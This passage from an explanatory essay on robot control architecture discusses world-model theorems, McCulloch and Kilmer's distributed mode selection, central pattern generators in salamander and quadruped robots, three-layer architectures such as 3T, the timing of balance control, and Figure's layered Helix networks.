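Toto could therefore travel to places that it could not sense at the time, using a map spread over many small parts instead of a central one. This ability answers the charge that decentralised robots cannot deal with absent things, but its reliance on a map weakens the claim that they can manage without models. A map of corridors is also much simpler than what a recipe requires. Designers of three-layer architectures accepted Kirsh's point and placed a planner above reactive layers like Allen's.

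### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take Brooks's 1991 essay as the classic statement that intelligent behaviour needs no model, and they prove a result against it. They define a world model as the probability of arriving in each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken. Their agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the shelf, gripping a cup and reaching the sink, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

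The theorem requires competence across many goals. With a failure rate δ of 0.1, for example, the agent must achieve each goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best possible policy would. If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer can then compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a sticking door opens on 80% of pushes and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.06 for one that can handle depth 101. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore contain accurate information about what its actions do.

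The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the agent will push the door ten times and may aim either for at most k openings or for more than k. Each option requires a different first action, so the first action reveals the agent's choice. An ideal agent chooses the more likely option. When k is 7, it aims for more than seven openings, which has a 68% chance. When k is 8, it aims for at most eight, which has a 62% chance. An observer can infer from the switch between 7 and 8 that the door opens on roughly 80% of pushes.

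Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's requirement, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. Accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and never acts at random. A kitchen violates most of these assumptions. A smashed glass does not become whole again, hinges wear out, and cupboard doors hide what is behind them.

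Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the last two assumptions. The result now covers agents that act at random, if their failure rate is below one half. It also extends to hidden states when the goals refer to the true state of the world, so that an agent may achieve a goal without receiving any sign of it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world. An owner who asks for the milk to be put in the refrigerator cares where the milk really is, so this request is closer to a goal about the true state. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

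Allen and Genghis do not contradict the theorem, because nobody could give either robot an arbitrary sequence of goals, so neither was general in the required sense. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be perfect without containing any information about the probabilities. That result allows for simple reflexes with no model. The theorem counts against the larger hope that a robot could handle many long tasks in unfamiliar places without containing any model.

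A model spread over many subsystems would satisfy the theorem, which refers only to the policy. Ten subsystems that jointly control one body have a joint policy, just as a single network has a policy, so an observer could recover the probabilities from the whole robot's behaviour even if no single subsystem contained them. Containing a model is also a weak condition here. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet it, and Richens and colleagues stress that they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

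Within its assumptions, then, the theorem contradicts the claim that a general robot can do without any model, but not Brooks's claim that a robot can do without a central symbolic model. Toto had a distributed model, although the theorem did not require one. Each of Toto's buttons set a single destination, which is a goal of depth one, and at that depth the theorem sets no useful limit on the error.

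## The case for non-specific commands to autonomous parts

When someone pressed one of Toto's buttons, the signal identified a destination, and the robot's separate behaviours drove it. Supporters of non-specific global commands would control most of a robot this way. A few signals would commit the whole robot to an activity or set how vigorously it moves, and the legs, arms and sensors would determine the details.

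Non-specific commands suit an open-ended environment because activities are much easier to list than situations. A household robot's main activities, such as fetching, cleaning, recharging and getting out of the way, might fit on one page. If each part senses what it needs for its own movements, designers don't have to specify in advance how the robot should clean every possible kitchen.

Such a robot needs both a way to choose one activity for the whole body and parts that can turn a vague signal into coordinated movement. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, on different robots.

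### McCulloch's exclusive modes

In the 1960s, the neurobiologist Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of cybernetics, and his colleague William Kilmer studied how animals choose among activities they cannot do at the same time, such as fighting, sleeping and running away. *The Reticular Formation Command and Control System* (Kilmer and McCulloch, 1969) lists 14 mutually exclusive modes of vertebrate behaviour, including eating, fleeing, hunting, grooming and building nests, and adds three possible ones, such as migrating. *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem?* (Humphries, Gurney and Prescott, 2005) puts McCulloch's total at about 25. A choice among 25 modes carries less than five bits of information, so by Ashby's law the parts of the body have to supply nearly all the variety in the animal's movements.

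McCulloch thought vertebrates make this choice in the reticular formation, a network of nerve cells in the core of the brainstem. Its largest cells spread their input branches in flat discs, stacked along the brainstem, and send long fibres up towards the midbrain and down to the spinal cord. Each disc can therefore receive signals from many senses and from other discs. Rats that have lost the higher parts of their brains can still walk, feed, groom themselves and escape danger, so some structure in the brainstem must be able to choose among these activities.

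It remains uncertain whether animals use this mechanism. *Behavioral functions of the reticular formation* (Siegel, 1979) reports that most cells in the middle part of the reticular formation respond to one or more senses, as McCulloch's theory requires. But recordings from freely moving cats have also led to a simpler hypothesis, that most cells in the reticular formation mainly activate small groups of muscles. A robot designer can try the mechanism either way.

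In McCulloch's theory, no disc is permanently in charge. Each of these modules can lead the others, and at any moment the lead goes to whichever one has the relevant information. *The Command and Control System of the Vertebrates*, a short paper by McCulloch and Kilmer for a 1965 congress, calls this arrangement "redundancy of potential command, in which the requisite information constitutes authority". Suppose a household robot has 12 such modules and only one receives a strong signal from the smoke detector. That module could switch the whole robot from cleaning to raising the alarm without approval from a central process.

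McCulloch's group intended the theory for robots as well as animals. *Development of Visual, Contact and Decision Subsystems* (Sutro, Convers and colleagues, 1967), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a Mars rover planned for NASA that would start with four modes: look, move, rest and maintenance. The rover could not look and move at once because nothing would stabilise its cameras while it drove. It would rest at night, when it was too dark to find a route. People on Earth would keep the highest level of command.

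The rover in this design still plans its actions after choosing a mode, according to *Control and Command Systems Concepts from Early Work on a Mars Rover* (de Blasio, Moreno-Díaz and Moreno-Díaz), a later account co-written by a member of the original group. The mode signal adjusts the sensors to collect the data that the mode needs and selects a suitable model of the surroundings. A planner then sets goals that fit the mode and sends high-level instructions to the motor systems, which convert them into movements. Direct connections from sensors to motors provide reflexes.

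### How the modules reach agreement

Kilmer, McCulloch and Jay Blum published a computer model of this process in 1969, and Kilmer revised it in 1997. The version that Humphries and colleagues restate has 12 modules and several sensory systems. Each sensory system gives every mode a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the mode is right. For each mode, a module receives the number from one randomly chosen sensory system, so it has only part of the evidence. It also receives numbers from two other modules, one through a descending connection and the other through an ascending one. These connections are usually short, since a module two places away is only a quarter as likely to be the source as an adjacent module.

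At each step, a module computes a score q for every mode k:

qₖ = (Xₖ² + Γ(Aₖ² + Bₖ²)) / (1 + 2Γ)

X is the number from the sensory system, A and B are the numbers from the two other modules, and Γ is the coupling, which sets how much weight A and B get. The module then divides each score by the sum of its scores, so its outputs add up to 1. The table shows one step with two modes and a coupling of 1.

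| Input | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Square for mode 1 | Square for mode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory system | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Descending connection | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Ascending connection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum of squares | | | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Score (sum divided by 3) | | | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| **Output** | | | **0.69** | **0.31** |

A plain average of the inputs would be (0.6, 0.4), so squaring has widened mode 1's lead. Squaring also gives more influence to confident inputs. Suppose two inputs mildly favour mode 2, with (0.4, 0.6) each, and the third strongly favours mode 1, with (0.9, 0.1). Mode 2 would win a majority vote, but the module's output favours mode 1, with (0.61, 0.39). In McCulloch's phrase, which de Blasio and colleagues repeat, modules with the relevant information "cry louder" and so recruit the others.

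However, the equations give more influence to modules with more confident outputs, even when those outputs are wrong. If a broken smoke detector always gave the alarm mode 0.99, the module connected to it would have as much influence as one that had detected a real fire.

The coupling starts at 0, so at first each module uses only its own evidence. It then rises by 0.25 a step to a limit of 2, where the other modules supply four-fifths of the weight. A mode counts as chosen when at least 10 of the 12 modules give it more than 0.51 and at least 10 give each of the other modes less than 0.49.

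The modules put their outputs on a shared set of wires, from which the other subsystems take their instructions. The theory has no single unit that declares the result, because the failure of such a unit would disable the whole robot. De Blasio and colleagues warn that the modules must therefore agree quickly. Until they do, the robot's wheels might act on the mode for leaving the room while its arm is still reaching for a plate.

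### A robot that has to recharge itself

Kilmer claimed that his revised model would always choose a mode within 30 steps. Humphries and colleagues ran it 10,000 times with random inputs from five sensory systems and a choice of four modes. In 1,501 runs, about 15%, it had not chosen a mode by step 30. Kilmer's version also gave every module new random partners at each step, which seems unlikely in a brain. When Humphries and colleagues kept the partners fixed throughout each run, the model failed to choose a mode about as often.

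They then tested the model as the controller of a small wheeled robot named Hemisson, mostly in simulation. The robot drove around a grey floor with two black tiles and two white ones. Its energy fell by 0.002 a second from a maximum of 1, so it could last at least 500 seconds. On a black tile it could fill a separate reserve, and on a white tile it could convert that reserve into usable energy, both at 0.027 a second. It had to choose repeatedly between wandering, avoiding an obstacle and using each kind of tile. If the model failed to choose within 30 steps, the robot stood still for a second before trying again.

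Formulas from an earlier experiment gave each action an urgency. When nothing touched the robot's bumpers, the urgency of wandering was 0.8 times the shortfall in the reserve plus 0.9 times the shortfall in energy. On a black tile, the urgency of staying to refill was three times the shortfall in the reserve. If the robot reached a black tile with a reserve of 0.5 and energy of 0.6, staying would have an urgency of 1.5 and wandering 0.76. Under the simplest rule, which picks the most urgent action, the robot would stay for about 12 seconds, until the reserve reached 0.83 and wandering became more urgent.

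That rule kept the simulated robot going for an average of 18,972 seconds, more than five hours. The robot lasted barely longer than the 500-second minimum both under the original model and when it chose actions at random. The model always settled on a mode in this test, but it chose the tiles too rarely and for too short a time. Humphries and colleagues conclude that its computations made the information worse. The best of five versions they tried with fixed random wiring kept the robot going for an average of 2,937 seconds. The controllers ranked in the same order in a few runs on the real robot.

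The wiring from the sensors probably explains much of the failure. Each of the four sensory systems carried the urgency of one action and sent only weak noise about the other three. Because each module's sources were random, on average only 3 of the 12 modules received the real urgency of any given action.

Humphries and colleagues therefore searched for better wiring with a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated selection and random change. Each of the 48 connections from the sensory systems to the 12 modules had four possible sources, so there were about 8 × 10²⁸ possible wirings. The algorithm started with 20 random wirings. In each generation, it kept the 10 that gave the robot the highest average energy over 3,000 seconds, combined them to make 10 more, and changed a few connections at random. Its best wiring appeared in the 14th generation.

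| Controller | Average energy over 3,000 seconds | Average survival in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.09 | Little more than 500 seconds |
| Original model | 0.10 | Little more than 500 seconds |
| Strongest signal | 0.67 | 18,972 seconds |
| Evolved wiring | 0.92 | 105,023 seconds |
| Evolved wiring, noisier inputs | 0.71 | 3,023 seconds |

The evolved wiring kept the robot alive for an average of 29 hours, and for more than 85 in its longest run. Good wirings were fairly common, since 52 of the 480 the algorithm tested scored higher on energy than the strongest-signal rule. In its only test on the real robot, the best wiring lasted more than 6,000 seconds.

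The comparison favours the evolved model, because the algorithm improved its wiring while nobody improved the urgency formulas that the strongest-signal rule depended on. In the evolved wiring, the urgency of recharging on a white tile reached the most modules, and the urgency of wandering reached the fewest. An engineer could give the strongest-signal rule a similar preference by changing the constants in its formulas. Humphries and colleagues accept that they have not shown their model to be better in general.

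The result with noisier inputs calls for more caution. That controller scored slightly higher on energy than the strongest-signal rule but survived only about a sixth as long, although the energy score was meant to predict survival time. On average, it lasted barely longer than the 3,000 seconds over which the algorithm had judged it. The strongest-signal rule also had an easier task because its inputs were less noisy.

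The evolved controllers sometimes failed to choose any action, and the robot stood still for a second. This happened at least once in every run, including the very long ones. A robot that can safely wait may therefore not need a selector that always reaches a decision, although a robot about to fall cannot wait.

### Fewer links with a central selector

Humphries and colleagues also argue for putting the choice of action in one place. If each of n behaviours can suppress every other behaviour directly, the robot needs n(n − 1) links. A central selector needs only one link from each behaviour and one back to it, or 2n in total. Adding an eleventh behaviour would therefore require two new links with a central selector, rather than 20. The Kilmer-McCulloch model needs three links for each mode in each module, so 12 modules need 36 links per mode.

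| Number of behaviours | Each suppresses all the others | Central selector | Kilmer-McCulloch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 144 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 360 |
| 25 | 600 | 50 | 900 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 100 | 1,800 |

Humphries and colleagues think vertebrates have a central selector partly because brains seem to limit their wiring. They propose that this selector is the basal ganglia, a group of structures below the surface of the forebrain, and that the reticular formation, in the brainstem, performs simpler selection. They also propose that the two systems work together in an intact animal, although how they do so is still unknown.

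The argument is weaker for a robot, because its programs can all send messages over one network without a separate wire for each pair. But someone still has to decide how strongly each behaviour should suppress each of the others, and a central selector reduces that work too.

A central selector of this kind decides which behaviour controls the body, but the chosen behaviour produces the movements, so the selector is not central command in the full sense. It shares one weakness with central command, which is that the robot can no longer choose at all if the selector fails. The Kilmer-McCulloch model spreads every mode across all its modules, and both Humphries and colleagues and de Blasio and colleagues expect it to keep working after some damage, but neither group reports testing this by removing modules. If 10 of the 12 modules have to agree, the model could lose at most two and still reach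 agreement, unless its designers also lowered the threshold.

### One signal for walking and swimming

Once a robot is in a mode, its parts still have to produce the movement. In animals, central pattern generators do much of this work. These are neural circuits that produce a rhythm, such as that of walking, without rhythmic input. A weak electric current applied to one region of a salamander's midbrain makes the animal walk. A stronger current makes it walk faster, and above a threshold it suddenly starts to swim. Ijspeert, Crespi and colleagues (2007), in *From swimming to walking with a salamander robot*, built an 85-centimetre robot to test an explanation for this change.

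The robot has six motors along its spine and one for each leg. A model of the spinal cord with 20 oscillators, units that each produce a repeating signal, controls the motors. Sixteen of the oscillators form a chain of eight along each side of the body, and the other four belong to the legs. Each oscillator has a phase θ, its position within the current cycle, and an amplitude r, which sets the size of the movement. It also has an output x, and three equations govern it:

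θ̇ᵢ = 2πνᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼwᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − φᵢⱼ)

r̈ᵢ = aᵢ[(aᵢ/4)(Rᵢ − rᵢ) − ṙᵢ]

xᵢ = rᵢ(1 + cos θᵢ)

The first equation sets how fast oscillator i moves through its cycle. Without connections, it would run at its own frequency, ν. Each connected oscillator j speeds it up or slows it down until the phase difference between them is near a preset value, φ. The size of this effect depends on the connection's weight, w, and oscillator j's amplitude, so an oscillator with zero amplitude doesn't affect the others.

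The second equation moves the amplitude smoothly towards a target, R, without overshooting it. With the robot's setting of a = 20, the amplitude gets about 90% of the way to a new target in 0.4 seconds. The third equation turns phase and amplitude into an output that swings between 0 and 2r. Each spine joint bends according to the difference between the outputs on its left and right sides, much as muscles on the two sides of an animal pull against each other.

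A single drive signal, d, sets the frequencies and target amplitudes. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, a leg oscillator's own frequency is 0.2d cycles per second, and it runs only when d is between 1 and 3. A body oscillator's own frequency is 0.2d + 0.3, and it runs when d is between 1 and 5.

| Drive | Leg oscillators alone | Body oscillators alone | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
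| Below 1 | Off | Off | Stays still |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Walks at 0.2 cycles per second |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Walks at 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Walks at 0.6 |
| Just above 3 | Off | 0.9 | Swims at 0.9 |
| 5 | Off | 1.3 | Swims at 1.3 |
| Above 5 | Off | Off | Stops |

During walking, the legs set the pace because their connections to the body have a weight of 30, compared with 10 for the connections within the body. At a drive of 2, a body oscillator on its own would run 0.3 cycles per second faster than the legs, or about 1.9 radians per second. A leg oscillator can change the body oscillator's speed by up to 30 × 0.39, or about 11.8 radians per second, so the body easily slows to match the legs. The legs also force the body into an S-shaped bend whose still points are near the shoulders and hips.

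When the drive rises above 3, the amplitude of the leg oscillators falls to zero and they stop influencing the body, which returns to its own faster rhythm. The connections between the body oscillators keep each one an eighth of a cycle behind the one in front, so about one complete wave fits along the body and travels from head to tail. Although the drive rises smoothly, the robot switches abruptly from walking to swimming, as the animal does. An operator turns the robot by sending a stronger drive to the side it should turn towards.

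The robot's speed depends heavily on the timing between its legs and spine, which the operator never has to specify. The gait was about 35% slower with the spine kept straight. When the spine bent the opposite way relative to the legs, the robot hardly moved forward.

Ijspeert and colleagues also tested one of the model's predictions on real spinal cords from five salamanders. They added chemicals that start the rhythm and recorded the nerve signals. In each intact cord, the signals to the body and leg muscles had about the same frequency. After they cut the cord into three pieces, the middle piece, which controls only the body, ran faster than the pieces that control the legs. The model had predicted this because its leg oscillators run at a lower frequency and slow the body oscillators.

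The robot walked at only 3 to 9 centimetres per second and, relative to its length, swam much more slowly than a real salamander. Its motor controllers measured joint angles, but its oscillators received no information from its surroundings. They would have run the same way if a foot had hit a stone or the robot had fallen into a pond, so an operator had to raise the drive at the water's edge. The robot still shows how parts can turn a simple signal into coordinated movement.

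### Legs that coordinate through the body

In *A Quadruped Robot Exhibiting Spontaneous Gait Transitions*, Owaki and Ishiguro (2017) built a two-kilogram, four-legged robot whose legs do respond to the ground. Each leg has its own motor, oscillator and foot pressure sensor. The oscillators don't send signals to one another. Each runs at a speed ω, which is the same for all four legs, with a correction that depends on the load on its own foot.

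The legs still influence one another because they carry the same body. When one foot lifts, the others bear more of the weight, and the sensors in those feet measure the change. Owaki and Ishiguro call this physical communication. The body transmits information that, in the salamander robot, the oscillators exchange through their connections.

On a treadmill, the robot changed its gait as ω was raised. At 6 radians per second, it walked, putting its feet down one after another. At 9, it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together. At 26, it galloped, with the two front feet landing together and then the two hind feet. Between the trot and the gallop, it cantered for about a second, as horses often do. Nobody had programmed any of these patterns, and trotting and galloping each used the least energy in the range of speeds where they appeared.

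The balance between ω and the load helps to explain the change. With the experiment's setting, a load of more than 1 newton can hold a leg at one point in its cycle when ω is 6, but the load has to exceed 4.3 newtons when ω is 26. If the robot stood evenly on four feet, each would carry about 5 newtons. Load therefore strongly affects the legs during walking, while at higher speeds they follow their own rhythm more closely.

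The experiment needed more than a single rising signal. Owaki and Ishiguro adjusted the treadmill's speed by hand and raised ω abruptly to cross an unstable range between trotting and galloping. At an ω of 12 or 14, the robot could settle into either of two patterns depending on how its legs were moving at the start, so an engineer could not predict its behaviour from the command alone. Each leg also had only one motor and no knee to control.

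Changes of gait are weak evidence for any particular controller, because several very different arrangements produce them. *A simple rule for quadrupedal gait generation determined by leg loading feedback* (Fukuoka, Habu and Fukui, 2015) simulates legs whose connections would normally make them trot. Load feedback turned the trot into walks, canters and gallops as the speed changed. *Brainless Walking* (Masuda, Naniwa and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-legged robot with no sensors or computer, and with each motor connected directly to the power supply. Raising the voltage changed the robot's gait from a pace, in which the two legs on one side move together, to a half-bound, a kind of leaping run.

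Animals can change gait without a command from the brain. The review *Adaptive Control Strategies for Interlimb Coordination in Legged Robots* describes experiments on cats whose spinal cords had been cut off from their brains. On a treadmill, the cats still changed between walking, trotting and galloping as the belt's speed changed, using information from the contact between their feet and the belt. Researchers have not agreed on why animals change gait when they do. *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions* notes that saving energy is the most widely accepted explanation but may not always hold for humans.

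### Octopus arms

An octopus arm is harder to control than a leg because it has no bones and can bend at any point in any direction. A brain that controlled it in detail would have to specify the shape of the whole arm from moment to moment. When an octopus reaches for something, it usually avoids most of this work by forming a bend near the base of the arm and moving it towards the tip, so that the arm straightens behind the bend.

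In *Control of Octopus Arm Extension by a Peripheral Motor Program* (2001), Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm by touch or electric current. The arm extended almost exactly as it does in an intact animal. They infer that the arm's own nerve circuits contain the basic program for reaching, which leaves the brain with a much simpler task.

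The experimenters provided the stimulus, so their results do not show that an arm can decide when to reach or what to reach for. Those choices would still have to come from the brain or from something that touched the arm. A robot arm with a similar program would need a start signal and a direction to extend in, but not a list of joint positions.

### What a weak command leaves out

A non-specific command can only trigger what the parts can already do. The salamander robot can walk, swim, turn and change speed, but no value of its drive signal will make it pick up a cup. The signal may also trigger the wrong ability. If an operator raises the drive above 3 on a dry floor, the robot folds its legs back and makes swimming movements, which can carry it along the ground only if its segments have passive wheels or something else that resists sideways sliding.

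Designers can add new abilities without rebuilding the old ones. Ijspeert and colleagues extended a robot's swimming circuit to produce walking by adding four leg oscillators and the connections they needed, without changing the connections within the body circuit. They also had to add a term to the equations to hold the legs against the body during swimming. Each new ability needs this kind of work, and someone has to realise that the robot will need the ability.

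The team behind the Mars rover planned an additional mode for difficulties such as a wheel wedged between two rocks. One mode can cover many ways of getting stuck, so the list of modes can stay short. But choosing the best mode will not solve a problem that none of the modes suits. The rover could then have turned to people on Earth for help, and a household robot might have to ask its owner.

Exclusive modes also suit some household work badly. A robot carrying plates through a room full of children has to watch out for the children at the same time, so carrying and watching cannot be exclusive modes. Reflexes that work in every mode would meet part of this need, as the direct connections from sensors to motors would have done in the rover. For anything more complicated, the designer has to define a combined mode or let the robot be in two modes at once, and either solution makes the list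 of modes longer or the choice of mode harder.

The largest gap is in how much information the command carries. Picking out one of 10,000 possible instructions takes about 13 bits, far more than a choice among 25 modes can carry. A "fetch" mode does not specify which object to fetch, where the object is or where to take it.

Whether the parts can fill that gap depends on what their sensors can detect. A foot can measure its own load, and a gripper can detect that a glass is slipping, so a weak command is enough for walking or holding on. No sensor in the arm can detect which of five cups the owner wants, so that information has to come from outside the arm. Once the designer adds the object and the destination to the command, the command begins to resemble the task frames in RCS. Many robots with layers that run at different speeds use these intermediate commands, and in some, training determines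 what the signals between the layers mean.

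## The case for layers running at different speeds

Supporters of layered control argue that planning and reacting are different jobs and that a robot should do them at different rates, with slow layers setting goals and fast layers producing the movements. A robot can take several seconds to work out which cup its owner wants, because the cups will stay where they are, but it will fall if it takes that long to catch itself after tripping on the way to the shelf.

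RCS also ran its levels at different rates, but every level did the same kind of work, breaking a task into smaller steps. The layers in a three-layer architecture run at different rates and use different methods.

### A repair robot on a space station

In *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe a three-layer architecture named 3T. The bottom layer consists of skills, small programs that continually turn sensor readings into motor commands. The middle layer, the sequencer, switches skills on and off by following a library of written routines. The top layer is a planner that works with goals, resources and timing.

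Their example is a robot that maintains the outside of a space station. A supervisor gives it a day's inspections and repairs, and the layers then work as follows:

1. The planner turns the requests into a partly ordered list of tasks. At one site, the robot has to travel there, attach itself, unload a repaired camera and detach.
2. For the first task, the planner finds a routine in the sequencer's library whose stated result matches what the task should achieve.
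3. The sequencer breaks the routine into smaller ones until it reaches skills. It switches on the skills it needs, along with monitors that watch for particular events.
4. The skills move the robot. When a monitor detects that the end of the docking arm is close enough to the site, the sequencer records the robot's arrival and ends the routine.
5. The planner marks the task as complete and starts the next one.

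The sequencer also stops or replaces skills if a time limit passes or the planner changes the plan. In the routine for attaching to a site, the robot uses a magnet if the hull is magnetic and otherwise grips the hull. The planner handles both methods as a single step, "attach", which keeps its search small. All three layers run at the same time, so the skills can keep the robot out of danger while the planner works.

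An earlier paper with the same title, Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues' *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, describes two alternatives to passing orders strictly down through the layers. In the first, the sequencer calls the planner only when a routine needs it, for instance to work out how to fit two parts together. In the second, which the team had not yet built, the planner and the sequencer both edit one list of tasks while the robot works.

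Many of the team's robots had no planner. One, Chip, used only skills and a sequencer to pick up hundreds of pieces of rubbish over many trials, and could run for several hours without difficulty. A good library of routines is evidently enough for much ordinary work. For less ordinary work, Bonasso and colleagues rely on the planner to combine routines in new orders, as STRIPS did for Shakey.

### Reactions for exceptional cases

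Simmons, one of the designers of TCA, divided the work differently in *Structured control for autonomous robots* (1994). The planned part of the controller handles normal situations by itself, and reactive behaviours handle exceptions. Engineers build the planned part first, then add reactions to make the robot more robust, whereas Brooks started with the reactions. Simmons also explicitly limits when and how each reaction becomes active, so that it does not interfere with other behaviours. For example, a robot carrying a tray might switch on a reaction that stops its wheels gently and switch off one that throws out an arm.

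Simmons used this approach on about half a dozen robots, including a six-legged rover. It suits a machine that can stand safely while its planner works on the next step. A two-legged robot starts to fall whenever its balance controller stops, so it has to react constantly, even in normal operation.

### Why balance cannot wait for a plan

A standing two-legged robot behaves roughly like a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the floor. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. For a small lean θ and a weight at height h, the equation of motion is

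θ̈ = (g/h)θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². An uncorrected fall therefore grows in proportion to e^(t/τ), with a time constant τ = √(h/g). If the weight is 0.9 metres up, τ is √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.3 seconds.

| Time without a correction | Growth of the lean |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.3% |
| 5 milliseconds | 1.7% |
| 125 milliseconds | 51% |
| 1 second | 27-fold |
| 4 seconds | About 540,000-fold |

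A lean of a tenth of a degree would grow to 2.7 degrees after one second. The equation holds only for small leans, so it can't give a realistic angle at four seconds, but the robot would have fallen by then. RoboDawn took more than eight seconds to compute its next few commands.

The calculation proves that a robot must correct its balance many times a second, but not that it needs a separate layer to do so. A single controller could both plan and balance if it could understand a kitchen and still respond every five milliseconds, so the case for separate layers depends on good planning being slow. At present it usually is, because the models that best understand scenes and instructions are also large and take longer to run.

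### Fast and coarse, slow and accurate

Even with unlimited money, a designer might face a trade-off between speed and accuracy in each part. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues studied this trade-off in the nervous system in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019). A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more information but more slowly. The nerve from the balance organs has about 20,000 fibres and steadies the eyes within about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thinner fibres, and visual tracking takes about 100 milliseconds.

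If you hold your head still and wave your hand from side to side, the hand blurs at one or two cycles a second, but if you hold your hand still and shake your head, the hand stays sharp up to about 20 cycles a second.

Nakahira and colleagues' main example is a mountain biker, who feels each bump only on hitting it but sees each turn in advance. They prove that a control loop's worst error, measured in units of the largest disturbance per time step, is at least

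max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)

T is the delay in steps, minus any advance warning, and R is the number of bits the loop carries per step. The first term is the error that builds up before a correction arrives, and the second is the error that remains because the correction is coarse. When the warning is longer than the delay, the first term disappears, so the loop's delay adds no error.

Suppose each extra step of delay provides one more bit of information, bumps and turns are equally large, and the rider sees turns ten steps ahead. One loop handles the bumps and another the turns.

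| Delay of the bump loop | Delay of the turn loop | Error from bumps | Error from turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.01 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The mixed pair in the last row beats every pair of identical loops, the best of which has both loops taking two steps. This supports giving the loops different speeds, but because all four rows have two loops, it does not show whether two loops work better than one undivided controller.

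Adding the two errors is valid only if bumps and turns are independent, each loop can handle its own disturbance, and the rider has enough warning. To test the sum, Nakahira and colleagues had four people follow a winding trail on a screen while a motor jerked their steering wheel. The error with both bumps and turns had a correlation of 0.57 with the sum of the errors from each alone, and did not differ significantly from that sum. But the volunteers sat still in a chair. On a real trail, a bump also shakes the rider's view of the next turn, so the total error may no longer equal the sum.

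The formula also describes a system that stays where a disturbance leaves it, and Nakahira and colleagues warn that unstable systems may behave differently. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, extend it to a system whose error multiplies by a factor a at every step. For a delay of T steps, the smallest possible worst-case error is

(1 + |a| + |a|² + … + |a|ᵀ⁻¹) + |a|ᵀ/(2ᴿ − |a|)

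For the falling robot, with steps of five milliseconds, a is about 1.017. The next table gives the first part of the formula, which comes from the delay alone.

| Delay | Error if a = 1 | Error if a = 1.017 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 1 | 1 |
| 100 milliseconds | 20 | 23.5 |
| 1 second | 200 | About 1,600 |
| 4 seconds | 800 | About 33 million |

Better cameras or a more capable model would not reduce these numbers, because accuracy affects only the second part of the formula. Greater precision therefore cannot help a slow controller stop a robot from falling.

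Matni and colleagues propose a general three-layer pattern, in which the top layer makes decisions, the middle one plans a path and the bottom one follows it. They also report a test in which ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walked on stepping stones. Its designers kept its feet on the stones with a barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a robot within a set of safe states. With the condition in both the planner and the fast controller, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. It failed five times with the condition in the fast controller alone, and six times with it in the planner alone. The test suggests that both the slower planner and the fast controller should account for safety, although it involved one robot and few failures.

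The theory cannot be used to decide how many layers to build. Matni and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the number of layers and each layer's job in their derivation.

### Helix and Helix 02

The American company Figure has built a layered controller for its humanoid robots entirely from neural networks. Figure's *Helix* describes the original version, which controlled the upper body with two networks, System 2 (S2) and System 1 (S1). *Introducing Helix 02*, published about a year later, describes a version that extends S1 to the whole body and adds a faster network, System 0 (S0). Both are the company's own accounts.

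| Network | What it receives | What it outputs | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Camera images, the robot's state and a verbal instruction | A learned vector, or list of numbers, that represents the goal | 7 to 9 times a second in the original Helix |
| S1 in Helix 02 | S2's vector, head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors and joint measurements | Targets for every joint, including the fingers | 200 times a second |
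| S0 | S1's targets, joint measurements and the motion of the body | Commands to the motors | 1,000 times a second |

If S2 runs eight times a second, S1 produces 25 sets of targets for each new vector from S2, and S0 sends 125 commands. The lean in the balance calculation would grow by 51% between S2's outputs but by 1.7% between S1's. By that calculation, S1 is fast enough to balance the robot. Figure still has S0 handle balance, along with contact, where forces can change within a few milliseconds.

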